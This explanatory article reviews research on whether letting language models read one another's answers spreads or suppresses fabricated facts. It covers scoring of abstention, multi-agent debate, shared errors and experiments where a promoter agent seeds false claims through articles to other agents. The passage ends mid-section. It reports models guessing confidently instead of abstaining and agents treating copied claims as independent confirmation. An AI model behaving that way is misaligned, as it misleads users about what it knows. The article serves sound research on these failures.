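# Does showing AI models each other's answers spread or suppress fabrication?

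## What counts as fabrication, abstention and peer exposure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make up facts. They can give a birthday, a court case or the meaning of an acronym just as confidently when nothing in their training supports it. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Developers increasingly let models read one another's work. Several models may answer a question and compare results, or one may pass its findings to the next. A model that sees other models' answers may drop a claim it made up, adopt one that another model made up, or answer that it does not know.

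Views differ on how seeing other models' answers affects fabrication. One view is that it suppresses fabrication, because models that invent answers separately will seldom invent the same one. Another is that it spreads fabrication, because a model cannot easily distinguish a peer's invented answers from those based on knowledge. A third is that it amplifies whatever answer most of the group started with, true or false.

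In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain is one body with those initials). They fabricated answers instead of abstaining, which would have meant saying that they did not know.

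The three chatbots answered separately. Suppose a fourth model makes up its own expansion, then reads the other three before giving its final answer. Four different answers are a fair sign that all four are guesses, and the model might withdraw its own. Or it might repeat the investment fund answer, because the mention of a stock exchange makes it more convincing. If all three peers had written "Perfect Guard Group Buy", the model would presumably be more likely to repeat that. *Peer exposure* means showing a model other models' answers before it gives its final answer.

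### Fabrication, error and lying

*Fabrication* means stating a specific claim as fact without the knowledge or evidence to support it, even if the claim happens to be true. A model that states a random birthday as fact will be right about once in 365 tries, but it has still fabricated the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which excludes correct guesses and includes some mistakes that involve no invention.

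An honest error is a mistake made on some real basis. If a thousand web pages carry the same wrong date, a model that repeats it is mistaken but has made nothing up. Miscounting is another example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. The evidence was in the question, but the model miscounted, probably because language models process text in chunks called tokens and don't see the letters directly.

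The same model did fabricate when asked for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai. Told to respond only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The right date is in autumn. Varying answers are a useful but imperfect sign of fabrication, because the letter counts varied too, and a model can also give the same invented answer every time.

Lying requires more than either, because a liar believes the claim is false and makes it to mislead. To show that a model lied, a researcher would need evidence that the right answer was available to it when it gave the wrong one. Nothing in the acronym or birthday cases suggests that it was.

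A model that lacks an answer can stay silent, but it can also honestly report the part it can support ("sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", in an example from Kalai and colleagues) or offer a guess labeled as one. It misreports what it knows if it presents a guess as knowledge, or if it says "I don't know" when it has the answer. The second error matters for peer exposure because peers can lead a model to abandon a right answer as well as a wrong one.

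*Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer a query. It gives three reasons for abstaining: the question as posed is unanswerable, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would violate human values such as safety and privacy. A refusal on safety grounds doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, so it has no bearing on fabrication. The survey also describes partial abstention, such as "I can't answer, but it might be...". These replies are often honest, but they are hard to grade.

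### Scoring three outcomes

A test of fabrication needs at least three outcomes: correct, wrong and abstained. If it marks answers only right or wrong, it cannot separate a model that invents an answer from one that admits ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has four outcomes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as no attempt. Models answer from memory, without web search, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

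From these counts comes the *guess rate*: of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Jackson and colleagues call it the hallucination rate and compute it as

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

The current version of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, keeps the formula.

According to figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers 48 out of 100 questions correctly. Its guess rate is 4 percent, which means it gives wrong answers to 4 percent of the other 52 questions, or about two. On the remaining 50, it abstains or gives a partly correct answer. The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so Argon scores 46. The rest of this table is calculated the same way. The counts for Claude Opus 5.5 are worked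 back from its net score and guess rate, and any one-point discrepancy is due to rounding.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 48 |

Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right of the three models but scores well below Carbon, because it answers half of the questions it cannot get right instead of abstaining. OpenAI's models guess even more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports guess rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at their highest effort setting. Leading models from the same period therefore differ almost fifteenfold in how often they guess.

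These figures can be compared only within one version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15 percent for Argon on the previous question set, a month before the 4 percent figure. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy.

A model can have a high guess rate and still make few mistakes, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't know. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrong on the other ten has a guess rate of 100 percent and makes ten mistakes, while a model that knows 20 and guesses wrong on a quarter of the rest has a guess rate of 25 percent and makes twenty. The rate only approximates fabrication, since it includes honest errors and leaves out inventions that happen to be true. The approximation is probably good for obscure factual questions when the model is told to abstain if unsure. It is worse for reasoning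 problems, where a wrong answer may be an honest slip.

### Why models guess

Fabrication stems partly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model learns very little from a birthday that appears only once in the training text, such as in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a freshly pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times. The result holds even if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know" and no errors.

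Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly doesn't because of how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

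A penalty changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points. A model that is 80 percent sure then gains by answering: 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 75 percent it breaks even. At 60 percent it loses, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and it should abstain. The net score on AA-Omniscience is the case L = 1, where answering pays above even odds.

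The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2 percent. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but with a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores about −210 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −46.

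When GPT-5-mini was instructed to make its best guess, its abstentions all but disappeared. Correct answers rose by about six points and wrong ones by about 56. So the model had been withholding candidate answers, and most of them were wrong. For fabrication, the relevant kind of *self-knowledge* is how well a model's own signals separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. A peer's answer could therefore affect a model in two ways, by changing its candidate answer or by changing how readily it states one.

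The algebra behind the incentive to guess is beyond dispute, but the claim that benchmark scores shaped the models' habits rests on an argument about how laboratories work. Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. Their experiments also show that telling models the scoring rules does not solve the problem. When Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were told the rules, they generally abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Yet at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, worse than a model that never answers. Gemini 4 Argon is better evidence that the habit can change, and that accuracy alone would hide the improvement. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found it 13 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra but only one point behind on the net score.

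### The moves a model can make

With three outcomes before peer exposure and three after it, there are nine possible moves.

| Before exposure | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Keeps a right answer | Harmful revision | Withdraws a right answer |
| **Wrong** | Beneficial revision | Stays wrong, with the same answer or another | Withdraws a wrong answer |
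| **Abstains** | Gains a right answer | Takes up a wrong answer | Still abstains |

A *harmful revision* is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing peers' answers, and a *beneficial revision* is the reverse. The bottom row and the right-hand column matter most for fabrication. The fourth model in the PGGB story suppresses its own fabrication if it moves from wrong to abstaining. Fabrication spreads when a model that had said "I don't know" repeats the investment fund answer, moving from abstaining to wrong. The middle cell is easy to overlook because a model that replaces its own invented answer with a peer's keeps the same score, even though it has deferred completely to the peer.

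Many experiments on peer exposure use a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of several printed options and "I don't know" is not among them. Such a test records only the moves between correct and wrong, which are the four cells in the upper left. It therefore measures error but cannot measure abstention. It hardly measures fabrication, because the experimenter wrote the options and the model had no need to invent anything.

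Forcing a model to answer can also distort the measured harm from peer exposure. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40 four-option questions and guesses about ten correctly. If peers then steer it to a wrong option every time, the experimenter counts about ten harmful revisions, though the model has lost no knowledge. Had abstention been allowed, the model might have abstained on those questions before seeing its peers' answers.

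Even with all nine cells, a single summary figure can mislead. Suppose a model starts with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions, a guess rate of 20 percent. After reading its peers' answers, it has 88 correct, 8 wrong and 4 abstentions. Its guess rate has risen to 67 percent even though it makes fewer mistakes, because only 12 questions remain in the denominator. Counting only wrong answers can instead make a model look too good, since a model that never answers gets none wrong. On the net score, such a model would have placed fourth of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. A study of peer exposure should therefore report the counts for all three outcomes, before and after.

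### Forms of exposure

Studies differ considerably in what they show a model of its peers' answers. Some show only a tally, such as "three of five models chose B", with no reasons or tone. This is much like the summary given to a *Delphi panel*, a group whose members make anonymous estimates, see a summary of them and revise over several rounds. Other studies let the model read what each peer wrote, including its arguments, its confidence and perhaps its name. A fabrication in these messages can include supporting detail that is also fabricated.

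In *multi-agent debate*, models answer, read each other's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds, so every model can influence the others. In a sequence, each model sees only the answers of those before it. This can lead to an *information cascade*, in which each participant follows earlier choices and ignores private evidence, so ten answers in a row may rest on the first two. In a chain, one model's output becomes the next one's input, as when a research agent passes notes to a writing agent. The receiving model may treat the notes as background material instead of a peer's opinion. It may also never have formed an answer of its own, in which case the "before" entry in the table can't be filled in.

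Experiments also differ in where the peer answers come from. A *planted answer* is one that the experimenters wrote or told a model to give, rather than one a model produced on its own. Planting answers lets experimenters control how many peers are wrong and how sure they sound, but it cannot show how often real peers would be wrong in that way. Some designs also let peers say that they do not know.

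Social psychologists found similar problems in people. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several people working with the experimenter had all named the same, plainly wrong line. Participants agreed with the wrong majority on about a third of these trials, while people judging alone almost never made a mistake.

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about the world, while under normative influence, a person goes along to meet others' expectations. They repeated Asch's task with participants who sat behind partitions and answered anonymously by pressing buttons. Participants made fewer errors, as expected if social pressure caused part of the effect, but they still made some.

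*Conformity* means giving up one's own answer for the one the peers gave, whether to protect one's standing in the group or because the peers' answer seems informative. A model has no standing to protect, although training on human approval may leave it with a tendency to agree that has much the same effect. The informational reason applies more easily to models, with one large difference. Asch's participants could see the lines they were judging, but a model that has never encountered the initials PGGB has nothing to check a peer's answer against, and that answer may be the best evidence available to it.

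The quality of that evidence depends on the peers. If they are usually right and answer independently, a model that adopts the answer they agree on has support for its claim and is not fabricating. But models with similar training data may have *shared errors*, where several of them make the same mistakes on the same questions. Their agreement is then weak evidence, and a model that repeats their answer about what PGGB stands for is no better informed than before.

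## The view that peer answers suppress fabrication

On this view, disagreement between models is a sign that at least one of them is making its answer up. Different models learn from much the same books and web pages, so two models that have both learned a person's birthday should give the same date. Models that haven't learned it have nothing to base a guess on, so their guesses should usually differ. A model that is shown the disagreement should then correct its answer or abstain. The argument fails if models tend to invent the same things, or if they don't act on the disagreement.

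When two models give the same birthday for a person, their agreement could be strong evidence that they know it. Two models that guess at random will agree about once in 365 tries. Suppose both know the same 200 birthdays out of 1,000 and guess the other 800 at random. They will agree on the 200 they know and on about two of the guesses, so about 99 percent of their matching answers rest on knowledge.

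Agreement can also make a group more accurate than its members. If three models are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, all three are right on 34.3 percent of questions and exactly two on 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. On the other 21.6 percent, at least two models are wrong. If the question has only two possible answers, those models outvote any model that is right. On an open question, such as what PGGB stands for, their invented answers will probably differ, which leaves no majority and gives the group a reason to abstain.

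In a vote, though, no model reads another's answer, so voting is not peer exposure. Exposure is worthwhile only if models use each other's answers in a way that works better than counting them.

### Debate between copies of one model

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT write short biographies of well-known computer scientists, read each other's drafts and revise their own. Accuracy rose from 66.0 percent for a single copy to 73.8 percent after two rounds of debate. A copy that reviewed only its own draft reached 68.3 percent. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, debate raised accuracy from 63.9 to 71.1 percent, each give or take almost five points.

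Du and colleagues' explanation of the gain largely matches this argument. When the model was uncertain about a fact, its copies gave different answers, and they tended to drop or change that fact as the debate went on. Each copy expressed high confidence when asked directly, so the disagreement revealed uncertainty that their own statements did not. When all the copies started with the same answer, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it. Du and colleagues suggested that "ease of persuasion" might be a measure of a model's confidence.

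The biography score measures only some of the errors in a biography. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of facts from Wikipedia, and the score left out any fact that the biography neither confirmed nor contradicted. A biography with six facts right and three wrong scores 67 percent. Cutting two of the wrong ones raises the score to 86 percent, even though the biography contains no new knowledge. It is fair for the score to rise when an invention is removed, but it falls only slightly when a true fact is removed. The score also missed inventions about anything not on the list. Some debates ended with every copy confidently affirming the same wrong answer, so a reader of the final text could not have seen that the copies had disagreed earlier.

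Later work confirmed that debate beats a single direct answer but found that methods using less computation do as well or better. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested Du's method and four other forms of debate on nine benchmarks with four models. With GPT-4o-mini, Du's method scored 74.7 percent on MMLU, against 65.3 percent for a direct answer. But a single copy reasoning step by step scored 80.7 percent, and a majority vote over several such attempts scored 82.1 percent. No form of debate beat step-by-step reasoning in more than 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

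A debate also gives each model a second try, which might help even without peers. To separate the two effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, asked teams of ten copies of a small model to revise their answers to hard math and science questions, either with or without seeing their peers' answers. Debate was no more accurate than revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. Both this study and Zhang's measured accuracy, so replacing a guess with an abstention would not have raised a model's score in either.

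Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, came closer to measuring fabrication itself. They gave three clinical tasks to four models. Each model worked alone and in three kinds of team made up of its own copies. A judge model split the reasoning behind each answer into single claims and checked them against reference material. On medical exam questions, it counted a claim as fabricated if the references could neither support nor refute it. This overstates fabrication, because some of those claims are true and well known to doctors.

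The teams got better task scores than the lone model in 23 of 36 comparisons, but they did not generally hallucinate less. The hallucination rate clearly changed in only 12 comparisons. It fell in four, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B.

One type of team applies the argument from disagreement as a rule. Three copies of a model answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support. On the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini's fabrications fell from 11.0 to 9.6 percent of claims under this rule. DeepSeek's rose from 14.7 to 17.4 percent, although it made slightly fewer claims that the references contradicted. These shifts are small and come from single runs, but a rule designed to filter out fabrications that appear in only one answer should not have raised DeepSeek's rate.

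Another experiment suggests why the models differ. Jang and colleagues showed each model the faulty claims in its own reasoning and asked it to rewrite the answer. GPT-5.4-mini cut its fabrications by a third, but Llama, whose hallucination rate rose most in teams, did not measurably improve. So a model may fail to correct its errors even when they are pointed out. DeepSeek did use the feedback, yet it fabricated more in a team, perhaps because there it had to find the faulty claims itself.

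### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used peers to decide whether a model should answer at all, whereas Du's copies had to produce an answer. In Cooperate, one of the paper's two methods, a model proposes an answer, several reviewers comment on it, and a judge model accepts or rejects it based on the comments. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model prompted to act as an expert in different fields.

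Compete uses something like Du's "ease of persuasion" to decide when a model should abstain. After a model answers a question, other models write alternative answers, each with a supporting passage. The first model then answers the question again, once with each passage, and abstains if its answer changes in most of the trials.

Feng and colleagues tried both methods with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT on four tasks: general knowledge, multi-step knowledge puzzles, commonsense inference and spotting propaganda techniques in news articles. They measured abstention accuracy, the share of questions where the model rightly answered or rightly abstained. The new methods improved on the best of 11 existing ones by up to 19.3 percent.

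Outside that best case, there was a large drawback. The counts below, calculated from the published rates, show what Compete did with ChatGPT's answers to 100 MMLU questions.

| ChatGPT's original answer | Gave the answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 32 | 38 |
| Wrong | 2 | 28 |

Without Compete, ChatGPT would have given about 30 wrong answers. Compete reduced that to two, but it withdrew more right answers than wrong ones. Its decisions were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a method that used no peers and abstained when ChatGPT's repeated answers disagreed.

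Compete is so strict because it instructs the other models to argue for a different answer, even if they would have agreed with the first one. It therefore tests whether a model keeps its answer when challenged, and a model can give up even a correct answer. Disagreement that isn't prompted should be a fairer signal, because peers that can answer correctly will usually confirm a correct answer.

Jang and colleagues cite Feng's and Du's work as evidence that collaboration reduces hallucination. But the teams they tested always gave a final answer, so their mixed results don't show whether peers can help a model abstain.

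### Fewer fabrications or less content

When models answer in a chain, each can correct or remove what the earlier ones wrote. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model wrote its own version after receiving the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers split every response into claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using a set of reference facts and a judge model.

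In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first response to about 0.352 for the second and 0.272 for the third. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Their rating of response quality, which covers coherence, completeness and usefulness, fell by an average of 0.017 from one model to the next.

Much of the improvement may have come from the choice of models. In these chains GPT-5.3 apparently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, since each model's average score matches the score for its position. Llama may write answers that score well in any position. The chains in which the order varied allow a fairer comparison. In those, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.417 when it answered first and between 0.326 and 0.338 when it answered last, a drop of about a fifth, with almost the same factual accuracy. This is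 the best evidence in the study that reading earlier answers reduced unsupported claims. In other experiments with chains, however, errors spread from one model to the next.

A lower score could mean that the models were more honest or that they said less. The score is an average over claims, so a response with four unsupported claims out of ten improves from 0.4 to 0.25 if a later model deletes two of them. (This treats each claim as either fully supported or not at all.) Jamshidi and colleagues tracked what happened to claims between one model and the next:

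| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still unsupported | 21.3% |
| Unsupported, but less so | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Became more wrong | 7.3% |
| True, but spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was about three times as common as deletion, so the chains did more than shorten the text. But factual accuracy fell slightly, when it should have risen if the later models had replaced that many fabrications with facts. Jamshidi and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes replaced specific content with "safer but less informative statements". This would explain both results, since a vague claim is easier to support than a precise one.

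Unlike dropping an invented claim, which is honest, dropping a true one only makes the response less useful. The clearest sign of honesty would be a later model saying it did not know something an earlier one had asserted, but the researchers did not measure abstention.

### Shared errors

The main objection to the argument is that models may invent the same things. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that have no true answer. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families made up concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and wrote four-option questions about them, marking one option as correct. They wrote 8,840 questions on 17 subjects and answered one another's without any other information.

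The models chose the marked option 54 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. When the first model had written a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, the figure rose to 86 percent, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. Refusals also nearly disappeared on these questions. Claude 3 Opus, the most cautious model, answered 44 percent of the questions written without a paragraph first and 87 percent of those written after one.

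Some of this agreement came from clues in the wording, such as the marked option often being the longest. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and matched the marked option on 35 percent of the first kind and 55 percent of the second, so clues probably don't explain all of it. Zhou and colleagues report similar results when the models answered freely, without printed options. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a model that treats an imaginary concept as real is fabricating, and in this study a peer would often have agreed with it.

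Even a modest overlap between the models' guesses weakens the birthday argument. Suppose each model guesses 1 January for 30 percent of the birthdays it doesn't know. They will then agree on about 73 of their 800 guesses instead of two, and about 27 percent of their matching answers will be fabrications instead of 1 percent.

Studies of ordinary exam questions also find that models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this is especially common among models that are accurate or have characteristics in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent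 of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 50 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27 to 38 percent expected by chance. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for the largest Claude model could be luck.

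All three studies used multiple-choice questions, so they measured error, not fabrication. Two models choosing among three wrong options will often pick the same one, but an open question allows many more wrong answers. Fabricated answers could therefore match much less often, as with the three chatbots that each gave PGGB a different meaning.

Copies of one model are likely to share the most errors, which is a problem for debates like Du's. Ding also examined GPT-4.1's answers when it was asked the same question fifty times. When at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. Adding copies does little to help. Hallucination rates barely changed when Jang and colleagues enlarged their teams from three copies to seven. If errors were independent and each model were right 70 percent of the time, the majority would be correct on 87.4 percent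 of questions with seven models, compared with 78.4 percent with three.

### Mixing models and sources

Supporters of debate reply that the group should be more diverse. Du and colleagues tested this on 20 math problems. Google's Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT 14, and the two solved 17 when they debated. Zhang and colleagues later had a randomly chosen model generate each debate participant's answer, and accuracy improved for all five forms of debate they tested.

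These gains may not last, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap most among the most accurate models. A mixed team can also improve just because it contains a better model. Jang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer for a team of Llama copies. Fabrications on the exam questions fell from 17.7 to 10.6 percent of claims, but the rate for GPT-5.4-mini alone was 11.0 percent, so the Llama answers added almost nothing.

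Diversity can also come from what the models read. When several models share a store of facts, the system usually retrieves only one version of a disputed fact, so the models don't see the conflict. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, instead passed all the conflicting versions to the debating models. The models' F1 score, a measure of answer accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by 0.34, and the number of false facts that got through fell from 22 to 7 out of 122. This supports the idea that models do better when they can see a disagreement. But the researchers planted the contradictions, so the models had a true version to compare with the false one. When a model invents an answer to an obscure question, its peers may have no true version to find.

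## The view that peer answers spread fabrication

A model that has never learned a person's birthday cannot tell a peer's invented date from a remembered one. On this view, it will tend to treat the invented date as evidence and repeat it. The next reader then finds two sources for the date, and neither shows that the first one made it up.

Copies do the most harm when a model counts them as separate evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then finds an article making the claim, and such an article is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true. The odds become 4 to 9, or 31 percent. If two more articles say the same and the model treats them as independent, the odds become

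(1 × 4 × 4 × 4) to 9,

which is 64 to 9, or 88 percent. But if the later authors simply copied the first, their articles add nothing, and the model should stay at 31 percent.

### One false claim among six agents

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which several AI assistants recommended a nonexistent smart wristband as a top choice after paid services published articles promoting it. To study how such claims spread, the researchers built a small group of agents, each a copy of a language model that could send messages, keep private notes and search a simulated web.

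The researchers wrote 540 false claims about invented things, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Rowan. They collected 1,618 real background pages, none of which mentioned the inventions. In each trial, they told one of six agents, the promoter, to argue for the claim and never change its position. The other five, which they call honest agents, had no instruction to favor either side.

The promoter began by sending a message and publishing an article. In each of the ten rounds that followed, every agent searched the web and saw the top three results, read the latest messages from the agents connected to it, and consulted its notes. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was unsure, and rewrote its notes. The promoter published a new article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

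The ten models accepted between 0 and 9.1 percent of the claims when asked about them without any messages or sources. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 percent, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Averaged over three such messaging arrangements, honest agents running Claude Opus 5 accepted 39.9 percent and those running GPT-5.5 accepted 50.4 percent. Larger models did not reliably accept fewer claims. In the Qwen family, acceptance rose from 85.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model to 94.5 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

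The table below shows seven of the models in trials where every agent could message every other. For the last column, the promoter was always Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers used a sample of 100 claims.

| Honest agents' model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds, same model as promoter | Accepted after ten rounds, Qwen3-8B as promoter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |
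| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |

Claude Opus 5 accepted far fewer claims from the small promoter than from a copy of itself. The two columns cover different sets of claims, but such a large gap suggests that well-written falsehoods are the main risk to strong models.

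These figures measure how often agents accepted a planted claim. Agents could abstain by answering "uncertain", but the published rates combine those answers with rejections. A follow-up test came closer to measuring fabrication. After a trial, the researchers asked each honest agent to recommend three items from the same category as the invented item in the claim. The request didn't name the invented item, but Claude Opus 5 included it in 15.3 percent of its answers, GPT-5.5 in 35.5 percent and Qwen3-32B in 75.8 percent.

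### When copies look like confirmation

Two transcripts from the study show agents miscounting their evidence. In a trial with GPT-5.5, an honest agent found the promoter's article about the Rowan wristband alongside two real pages about other Xiaomi products. It answered "uncertain" because only one source mentioned the Rowan. In the next round, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the promoter and two by honest agents that had already accepted the claim. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

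In a trial with Claude Sonnet 5, an agent doubted, for the same reason, that Amazon had a division called Project Bindweed. After a second article appeared, the agent wrote that "two independent sources now explicitly confirm" the division. Waiting for a second source is sensible, but it fails if the second source relies on the first.

For weaker models, though, repetition hardly mattered. Yu and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B's three channels of information on and off. The model accepted 85.0 percent of claims with web search alone, 27.5 percent with messages alone and 6.6 percent with its notes alone, compared with 84.4 percent with all three. Acceptance was still 83.1 percent when honest agents could not publish. In a test with no interaction, the model accepted 88.1 percent of claims when just one of ten search results was a false article.

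Qwen3-8B mostly accepted what it found in a search, whether or not its peers agreed. Messages alone, the condition closest to ordinary peer exposure, raised its acceptance rate well above the 4.1 percent measured when it was asked on its own, but to less than a third of the rate with web search. The researchers did not run this comparison on the stronger models, and judging from the transcripts, repetition may matter more for those.

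Models accept a claim somewhat less often when it contradicts what they know. Across four Qwen models, average acceptance fell from 97.8 percent for the most plausible claims, such as a pop group gaining a member, to 82.4 percent for the impossible ones. Some of the claims labeled impossible are less absurd than others. One says that a 2024 paper identified a largest prime number. There is no largest prime, but a mistaken paper could announce one. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent rejected this claim by citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A claim about a new wristband can't be disproved this way. The Qwen models accepted 98.1 percent of claims about commerce, compared with 72.4 percent in mathematics.

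### After the promoter leaves

In another set of trials, the promoter stopped acting at round five, but its articles and the honest agents' notes remained. Over the next five rounds, acceptance at each level of plausibility moved by no more than 0.8 points. Leaving the promoter active would have added at most 2.6 points. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Truth Is Distributed* that false testimony can persist among honest agents after the deceiver has gone. The persistence in Yu's trials is not very surprising, since a search still returned the false articles. Those trials also used only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

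They then tried four remedies on Qwen3-8B:

| Remedy | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% |
| An "official source" label on the real background pages | 83.4% |
| One article refuting the claim, added after round five | 57.1% |
| A correction sent to every honest agent after round five | 27.8% |

The label probably failed because the invented item didn't appear in the real pages, so marking those pages as official gave the agents no reason to doubt the item. The two corrections worked better because they addressed the claim itself. But someone has to know a claim is false before they can correct it, and they seldom do when a model has just made it up.

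### Errors passed down a chain

In a chain, a falsehood can also change form as agents pass it on. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports from company filings. A Researcher extracted figures, an Analyst computed changes and ratios from them, a Writer turned the analysis into prose, and a Reviewer checked the result for consistency. Only the Researcher worked from the filings, and each later agent saw only the text written by the one before it.

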